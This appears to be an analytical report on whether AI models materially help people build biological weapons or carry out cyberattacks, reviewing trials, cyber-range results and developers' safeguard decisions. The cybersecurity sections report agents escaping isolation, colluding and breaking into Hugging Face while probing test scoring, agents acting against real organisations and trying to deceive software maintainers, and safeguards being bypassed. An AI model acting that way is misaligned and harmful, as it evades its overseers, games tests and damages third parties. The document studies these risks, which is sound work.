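The last row shows 5.2% against 6.6%. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the trial was registered in advance, which left little room to influence the main result.

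### Four successes against five

One more success in the AI group would have made the two success rates almost identical. Two more successes in the AI group and one fewer in the other group would have changed the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's from 0.79 to about 1.5. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

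Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

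The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but much better evidence against a very large effect, because the interval excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people completed the sequence without AI, a multiplier of 1.32 would mean that about 8.7% complete it with AI, and the top of the interval would mean about 15.5%.

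The best guess is that AI gives a small benefit, about two extra successes for every hundred beginners. Whether that matters for security depends heavily on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much harder the other steps are.

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's higher success rate was statistically significant. But the researchers tested several tasks in two ways, so one significant result could easily be luck. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who passes an early step is more likely to pass the later ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be.

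Most experts had expected higher success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' medians, 30% and 40%, were the furthest off, but they imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core sequence. The virologists therefore seem to have misjudged the ability of beginners more than the effect of AI.

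### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the part of laboratory work that people learn by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to describe.

The AI group also became less confident in its models between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. By contrast, the software developers in METR's 2025 trial continued to believe that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This may be because a dead cell culture is easier to notice than a few lost minutes.

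However, tacit knowledge explains only part of the failure. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the trial. They read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, looking mainly at DNA assembly. Part of that task was choosing the right pieces of DNA, which people could do entirely at a computer.

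In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials. By their last attempt, 27 of them were using the wrong DNA and another four were using the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, but many of those 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, some of them wrong. The original count gives a success rate of 21%, which made the problem appear to be in the lab work.

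The models had often given wrong advice on these choices. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. Better advice alone might still have helped many beginners, although 17 of the 29 who had the right materials and method failed.

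An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also distinguished between what people learn from AI and what they can then do. It had about ten participants, too few for a significant result, and was more useful for observing how beginners worked with the models.

### Trials on paper

Most other trials have asked people to write plans or answer questions. In 2024 RAND published a trial in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). With so few teams, the trial could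 have detected only a large difference.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the same period with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken some biology. It randomly gave some people in each group the model and restricted the rest to the internet. On a ten-point scale, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The study had a control group, although Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's assessments as lacking them.

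Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 found a larger effect. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported this as 2.53 times the unaided score, and the result contributed to its decision to switch on stronger safeguards. The ratio is imprecise because the unaided score was low and uncertain. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.4.

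Later Anthropic trials used trained biologists and harder virology tasks, but still involved no lab work. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those using only the internet. In the 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. That difference was statistically significant, but graders judged even the best plans not fully workable. These results don't show a trend across models, because the participants and tasks also changed.

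### Beginners who beat experts

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions and computer tasks with known answers instead of on plans. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computational task each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI. The models were from 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

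In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The researchers report that AI made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are for the odds of a correct answer. The gain is large, and the interval excludes a small one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with about 22% for experts who couldn't use AI. Beginners with AI also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is unfair to them if the beginners had longer.

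On most tests, a model working alone scored higher than beginners using several models. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% and beginners with AI scored 25%. The beginners sometimes abandoned a correct answer or failed to get one from the model. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Beginners with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, though a few participants had found that exam's questions online.

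AI made no clear difference on a long virus-design task, where beginners scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper but did not give it to the models. They suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the literature. If they are right, part of AI's benefit on other tasks comes from finding the right source, and that benefit should be smaller for people who already have the source. The result is uncertain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

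Gains varied widely within this one study, which is a good reason not to treat 4.16 as a general measure of how much AI helps beginners. The written tests also relied on just ten people, some participants had experience testing language models, and all participants knew when they were using AI.

Zhang and colleagues also write that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards. According to their detailed results, this figure counts participants who gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because it would include anyone the models never refused.

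### Amazon's test for uplift that matters

Trials like these are hard to compare because they differ in participants, tasks and grading. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, propose defining these in advance. Under their framework, participants in biology and chemistry trials must have taken a relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field. Their plans must cover the stages from getting materials to using the weapon, and specialists grade each stage without knowing who used AI.

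The model gives "material uplift" if it improves any one of the scores by at least 10% of the scale. The improvement must also be statistically significant after a correction for testing many scores, and it must appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one.

Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, about 275 of them in biology and chemistry. For each type of weapon, one group wrote plans with the internet, one with the model, and one with the internet on the first day before revising them with the model on the second. They found no material uplift in biology or chemistry. Only the results for radiological weapons met the definition of material uplift, and Amazon says it changed the model and repeated the test before wider release.

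This trial is much larger than Anthropic's, and its definitions are clear. But requiring a result to pass twice, with a strict correction, makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is the opposite of what Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety work. The revision test is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could come from having another day to think.

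Experts rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. Poor instructions therefore can't fully explain the lack of material uplift, at least in chemistry. Participants may have found much of the same information online, or failed to turn good instructions into a better plan.

### Why a better plan may still fail

A more complete written plan can earn a higher score and still fail in the lab, because an experiment usually works only if every essential part is right. Suppose a job has ten essential parts and a plan earns one mark for each part it gets right. If a model helps a beginner raise their score from four to seven, the score improves by 75%, but both plans would fail.

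The DNA task shows that even a laboratory trial can overstate people's success. The original count gave credit to people who ordered the right pieces of DNA along with wrong ones. By that measure, nearly everyone who ordered materials succeeded, but almost half then used the wrong DNA.

Language models are also good at producing text that looks complete. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants using AI wrote longer, slightly less clear answers with more step-by-step lists. Length can't explain the higher scores on questions with fixed answers, but it could raise scores in trials where experts grade long plans.

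Lack of practice is the other obstacle. A model can give a beginner a good answer in seconds about how to keep cells free of contamination, but the beginner may still contaminate them and not find out for days, which limits how many times the work can be repeated in eight weeks. Outside a trial, the person would also have to find the equipment and materials that Active Site supplied.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also distinguishes digital from physical work and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis. The evidence for that is decent, but Amazon's trial found no material uplift in written biology plans, and in Active Site's laboratory, models did not give people the help they needed on a digital task. The model's accuracy and how the trial counts success probably matter as much as whether the task is digital or physical.

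### Would trained scientists gain more?

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can get more out of AI because they recognise wrong answers and know what to ask next. OpenAI's 2024 trial weakly supports this, since the biologists' accuracy rose more than the students'. A counterargument is that experts need less help. In METR's trial, for example, AI slowed down experienced developers who knew their code well.

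I think people who are good at laboratory work but new to a particular field probably have the most to gain from AI. They have the practical skill that the beginners lacked, and they can catch at least some bad advice. Similarly, according to the review, specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Many working scientists fit this description, as would a more worrying kind of attacker than a beginner.

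The existing trials don't show how much AI helps experts. In Active Site's trial, prior experience in biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but very few participants had much experience. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested experts. In a post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's co-authors says such a trial would be harder because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and work with possible military uses needs closer oversight. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerns replacing scarce specialists, so a trial of beginners provides little evidence about whether a model has reached it.

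### Harmless tasks as a guide to harmful ones

Active Site's tasks were easier in several ways than making a dangerous virus. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately rather than as parts of one project. The virus in the trial was easier to make than influenza, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. A real attacker would face these difficulties, so the success rates probably overstate what beginners could do in the same time.

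An attacker would also have advantages over the participants, who worked half-days for eight weeks and could not study at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could spend a year on the project. In its post, METR adds that users may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, and that other companies may take months to build tools around it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can help interpret photographs of experiments. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't obvious that more practice with the models would have helped much.

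These differences affect the success rates more directly than they affect the ratio between the groups. The ratio is too low if AI helps mostly with the stages the trial left out, and it may be too high if those stages depend on money and equipment.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing the assumption with other harmless tasks. Researchers would describe each task by its features, measure how similar the tasks are, and see whether results on one predict results on another. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring an R² above 0.25, meaning that the predictions explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. That is a low bar for a decision about weapons, and researchers still would not have directly tested whether results on harmless tasks predict results on a harmful one.

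Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters believed success at Active Site's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus. After hearing the trial's result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a fivefold benefit from AI in a later trial would raise it to 0.7%. Their opinions are useful for interpreting the trial, but they had just badly overestimated how much AI would help in it.

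### Newer models without a laboratory trial

By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a wet-laboratory trial of what people can do with 2026 models. The newest model in Active Site's first trial was Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and participants had it for less than a week. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and models, and the models in Active Site's trial are now old.

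There are good reasons to expect a larger effect today. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in the DNA task, and that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written questions, which beginners often write. But a right answer in a rerun doesn't show that the model would help someone in the lab, and the people who failed despite having the right materials and method would still need practice.

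Researchers could also try to predict the benefit of a new model from its test scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of this form:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a score on a standard test, and each β is the weight given to that score in estimating the benefit to users. Once earlier trials had supplied the weights, developers could estimate U for a new model within days and run full trials only when the estimate was high. The idea is sensible but premature for laboratory work, because there is only one large trial to fit the weights to, participants in that trial could switch between many models, and models already score near the maximum on several of the obvious tests.

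In its post, METR recommends running laboratory trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although a repeat should be quicker, and adding another model costs little. METR sees the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. It considers it acceptable for a model to be on sale for months before the trial is finished, provided that misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download.

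A repeat of the trial would also need more participants. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, the same number as succeeded without AI in the 2025 trial. If the forecasters are right, another trial of the same size would almost certainly find no significant difference.

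## Cybersecurity, where the highest danger level was declared

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, which none of its models has reached in biology. OpenAI could conclude this in large part because cybersecurity testers can watch a model carry out an actual attack. Breaking into a copy of a real program on an isolated computer harms nobody, whereas biology trials have to rely on harmless stand-ins.

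The earlier evidence was mostly test scores. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and use a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges of the UK's AI Security Institute. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

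Models soon became too capable for these tests to measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but nobody could tell by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's own tests also became too easy, and it retired two of those it had used for its High level.

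### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's harder test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

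| Model | Full completions in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The study doesn't name the best US models, but they may well be GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which The Decoder describes as nearly completing the whole simulation.

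Mythos Preview's three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across ten runs. Its other seven runs averaged just under 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Perhaps a few steps near the middle are very hard, and a model that gets past them usually finishes.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would produce results at least as far apart as three and six completions more than a third of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also completed a simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that simulation before.

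### Flaws found and fixed

Defenders can fix the flaws that models find, and Firefox is the best-documented case. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. In April Mozilla said its latest release fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview.

This is unusually good evidence of usefulness, because the people who had to fix the flaws confirmed them. Mozilla also said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The models' main contribution was therefore finding many flaws quickly, which is very valuable when elite researchers are scarce.

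Models also quickly became better at attacking Firefox. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a similar test. Both tests left out some of Firefox's normal protections, so the attacks would not have worked on an ordinary user. Still, the model that could give defenders a lot of help in February was poor at writing attacks, and by April the best model no longer had that weakness.

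The public confirmation is less specific for Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found several flaws in the Linux kernel, combined them to take full control of a machine, and reported them to the maintainers, who fixed them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, had said in March that AI-assisted bug reports had recently gone from junk to real, but he was describing such reports in general and not vouching for Anthropic's.

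AISI used frontier models to look for security mistakes in how it had set up its own research platform. Every model found something worth fixing, and AISI thinks any recent language model is likely to be somewhat useful to defenders. AISI doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Until developers patch a flaw, finding it helps defenders only if attackers don't know about it too.

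### Holding back Mythos Preview

That was Anthropic's main reason for not releasing Mythos Preview to the public. It announced the model on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and maintainers of important software use the model for defensive work.

Anthropic's restriction soon looked less effective, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on AISI's tests and was already available in ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in only six hours, and suggested that Anthropic hadn't needed its restriction. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

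Even a few weeks' head start lets defenders fix some flaws, which weakens the argument against the restriction. But one company can't make the head start long by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits that estimate, since it got about as far in the simulated attack as Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

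Kimi K3 also completed the attack once, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### How OpenAI reached Critical

OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and either is enough:

- With no human help, it can find flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't know about, and turn them into working attacks on many critical systems that are hardened, meaning strongly protected.
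- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had earlier rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the level it first applied to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution in February. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. On September 1, it said that Astra did meet the definition of Critical.

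Some of the evidence still came from test scores. ExploitBench measures how severe an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra scored 100%. In UK AISI and CAISI's July tests, the best models reached the highest severity on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's figure for Astra is more generous because it counts a flaw as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

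OpenAI suspects that Astra had memorized some of the answers. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most convincing evidence came from OpenAI's laboratory tests, in which Astra attacked real software. In one test, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal. They could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that took control of the computer through the browser. The experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the released browser's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took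 another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the names of the products. That is sensible while the maintainers are fixing the flaws, but it means outsiders can't yet check the central evidence.

The security company Irregular ran the main outside test and reached a more limited conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

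| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Astra's successes included finding a previously unknown flaw that let it run commands on servers that use a popular database, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

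This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's finding. The two may have used "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more resources in OpenAI's tests, where it could use up to 64 helper agents. But the first part of the definition also requires success against many critical systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples are one browser and one operating system. On a strict reading, the evidence doesn't quite show that Astra meets the definition. OpenAI still had good reason to act as if it did, because a model that can break into a current browser in two days without human ideas could do enormous damage.

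OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could slow or stop other users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

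By then, OpenAI's agents had already carried out a real attack. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, while OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Astra was not one of the models involved.

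In an independent investigation published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to understand how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers. No human attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agents to target Hugging Face.

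A test like ExploitGym measures how often a model succeeds at assigned attacks. OpenAI couldn't have learned from even a perfect score that hundreds of agents might cooperate or choose a real company as a target. Tests of ability and tests of behaviour are usually separate, but the danger in this case came from the combination of ability and behaviour.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because it was one event under conditions that differed from ordinary use. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. That is reassuring about customer use, but less informative about models that a company is still training and testing.

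OpenAI also built a new test based on the incident, in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But on September 28 AISI reported that, in a different simulation, Astra attacked software that other programs depend on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. A good result on a test based on a past incident is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cause a different one.

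### What the missing defenders change

The main objection to AISI's simulated attack is that no security team defends the network. Models also face no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that the attack could be completed. AISI accepts this and concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. In spring, AISI said it was working on simulations with active defences, but it had announced no results from them on its blog by late October.

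The Hugging Face intrusion partly answers the objection, because the agents broke into the systems of a real company rather than a target built for testing. A criminal group could also afford an attack with 700 agents. A full-length simulated attack with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 700 such runs would cost about $60,000. The real cost of the July attack may have been very different.

In another case, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

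AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 of its own test runs in which agents had open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive the people running it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

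An alert defender stopped an attack, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful, not on a technical barrier. AISI's own security team contained the activity within an hour of noticing it, but by then it had been going on for three days.

Together these incidents strongly suggest that models can break into more than undefended simulations. They don't show that a model could break into a bank or a power company with a good security team, and Irregular's results are mild evidence that Astra would struggle to do so. OpenAI's laboratory attacks don't settle the question either, because a well-protected browser is different from a network with people watching it. A simulation with active defenders would let testers measure how often defenders notice an attack in time, which can't be estimated from a handful of incidents.

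## Safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity was unusual. Developers have mostly switched on a threshold's safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had reached it, without concluding that it had. The difference is easy to miss because the safeguards can be the same either way.

A developer can say that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that testing can't rule the capability out, or that the model has it. In the main cases before Astra, and for Claude Opus 5, no developer's safety document said that the model had it. Several made different statements about different dangers:

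| Model | Judged absent | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Substantial help to state weapons programmes | Significant help to people with basic training |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in cybersecurity | High in biology and chemistry |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | – | Significant help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High in AI self-improvement | High in cybersecurity, and in biology and chemistry |
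| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | CB-2, novel weapons | CB-1, known weapons |

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. It wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

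Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy at the time required the stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one.

The test results in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
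| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules the danger out; over 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| DNA designs that avoid suppliers' checks | A workable design that evades several checks | None |
| Four sets of laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three |

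Opus 4 exceeded the threshold for concern only on the Virology Capabilities Test and one of the long tasks. The virology test was no longer informative, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on it and Anthropic had released that model under weaker protections.

Anthropic's reasoning relied heavily on the planning trial, although the result was in the range it had called acceptable. This was reasonable, because the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.4, which includes values well above 2.8. But the trial was poorly suited to showing that the danger was real. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the unaided score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the fivefold mark, though Anthropic also listed an alternative, a "raw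 uplift" of 0.8.

Human evaluators also gave reasons for caution. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Some outside testers said that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. However, every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, to be below the threshold despite some high scores. Its results on the two long tasks, 55% and 63.5%, also fell in the range where Anthropic wanted more evidence, and it beat the experts in virology. But people using it to plan scored only 1.7 times as high as those without AI, and the Deloitte specialists found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.

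For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards. It also added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model, so that stealing the model's large files would take longer and be easier to detect. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed the model did not need them.

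### ChatGPT agent and the models after it

ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it wrote in the system card that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI made this decision because it thought its previous models were already close to High and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level, not because of any single result. This is a good argument, since a company that compares each model only with the one before it might never see a change large enough to act on.

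The improvements were small. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did better when it could search for sources, answering four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding the right papers, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers thought this ability to find sources would be particularly useful to an attacker.

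OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. The specialists thought it could help graduate students and researchers from other fields a lot, if those users already had laboratory experience and judgement. They also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote on X that it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He accepted that the company couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous, and based his argument on what could happen if the company was wrong.

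OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed help with risky biology. A fast classifier checked all of the model's traffic for biology and sent any it found to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see it. The slower model caught 84% of the dangerous material on a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI also banned accounts and patched seven universal attacks that UK AISI had found.

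OpenAI made the same decision for later models. It used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 in August 2025. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simply noted that it was treating the model as High in biology, as it had other GPT-5-series models.

### Google's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sets an "alert threshold" on certain tests. An alert means that a model may be reaching one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, not that it has been found to have reached one.

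In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for long reasoning, might have reached the alert threshold for significantly helping people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. The model had also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. Google took precautionary measures while it continued to evaluate the risks.

This is a clearer way to report uncertainty than OpenAI's. OpenAI uses "High" both for models it believes have a capability and for models where it can't tell, so readers have to check the system card to find out which it means.

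### GPT-5.3-Codex

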